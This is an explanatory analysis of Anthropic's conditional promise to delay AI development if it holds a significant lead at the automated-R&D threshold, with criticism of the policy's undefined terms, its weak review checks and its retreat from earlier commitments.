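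Anthropic may already have met the condition about its own models. Zinner quotes a November 10 securities filing in which the company determined that it had met the research threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. In an assessment dated the day before, the company concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't meet the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July 15 had met the threshold, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not. The filing doesn't give a date for the expected models, so it's unclear whether Anthropic will "imminently" have one.

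The condition about competitors is almost certainly not met. OpenAI is weeks or a few months behind, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no one else will soon have a similar model. The promise therefore probably doesn't require any delay now, even if Anthropic's own models qualify.

The same appendix covers close competitors that are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their efforts and delay until it does. Neither promise applies if a close competitor is careless, which may be the most likely case. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety and Google DeepMind a D, and failed the six other companies it graded.

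Even if both conditions held, nobody outside Anthropic could work out how long it had promised to wait, because the policy doesn't define "significant" or "soon". If the company's lead is L months and a significant lead is at least S months, it has promised to wait at most L − S months. With a five-month lead, that is four months if S is one, two months if S is three, and zero if S is six.

The promise also requires stronger evidence to take effect than to lapse. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that no competitor is close before the promise applies, but can end a delay once it no longer believes that its lead is significant. It may also notice too late that its own models qualify. Zinner reports that the company admitted in an amended filing of November 2 that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. If Anthropic recognises two months late that its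 models have reached the threshold, it has two months less of its lead to use.

Anthropic's judgement is subject to two checks. The policy requires an outside review if a risk report covers highly capable models and leaves out information readers need to assess its conclusions. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report. But the evidence on leads is likely to be commercially sensitive, and neither check requires Anthropic to define a significant lead.

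Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed this unconditional commitment in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company now commits to safety only if it is in the lead, and could change its mind again. The Future of Life Institute says even the industry's leaders in safety are retreating from earlier commitments.

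Anthropic replies that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

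This is a serious argument against a long unilateral pause, but a weaker one for leaving "significant" undefined, since a company could name a number of months and still keep the exception for close rivals. The argument also depends on Anthropic's presence at the frontier making other companies safer, which Mowshowitz doubts because Anthropic's example also encourages them to race.

Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when its policy doesn't require it, and says in the current version that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October filing as saying that it would not slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic announced the six-week delay, although its rivals had not promised to do the same. It was apparently willing to give up weeks voluntarily, but that is not much evidence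 that it would give up many months.

Anthropic may soon revise its approach. It plans to publish a policy framework by January 15, 2027, on how fast AI development should proceed (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).
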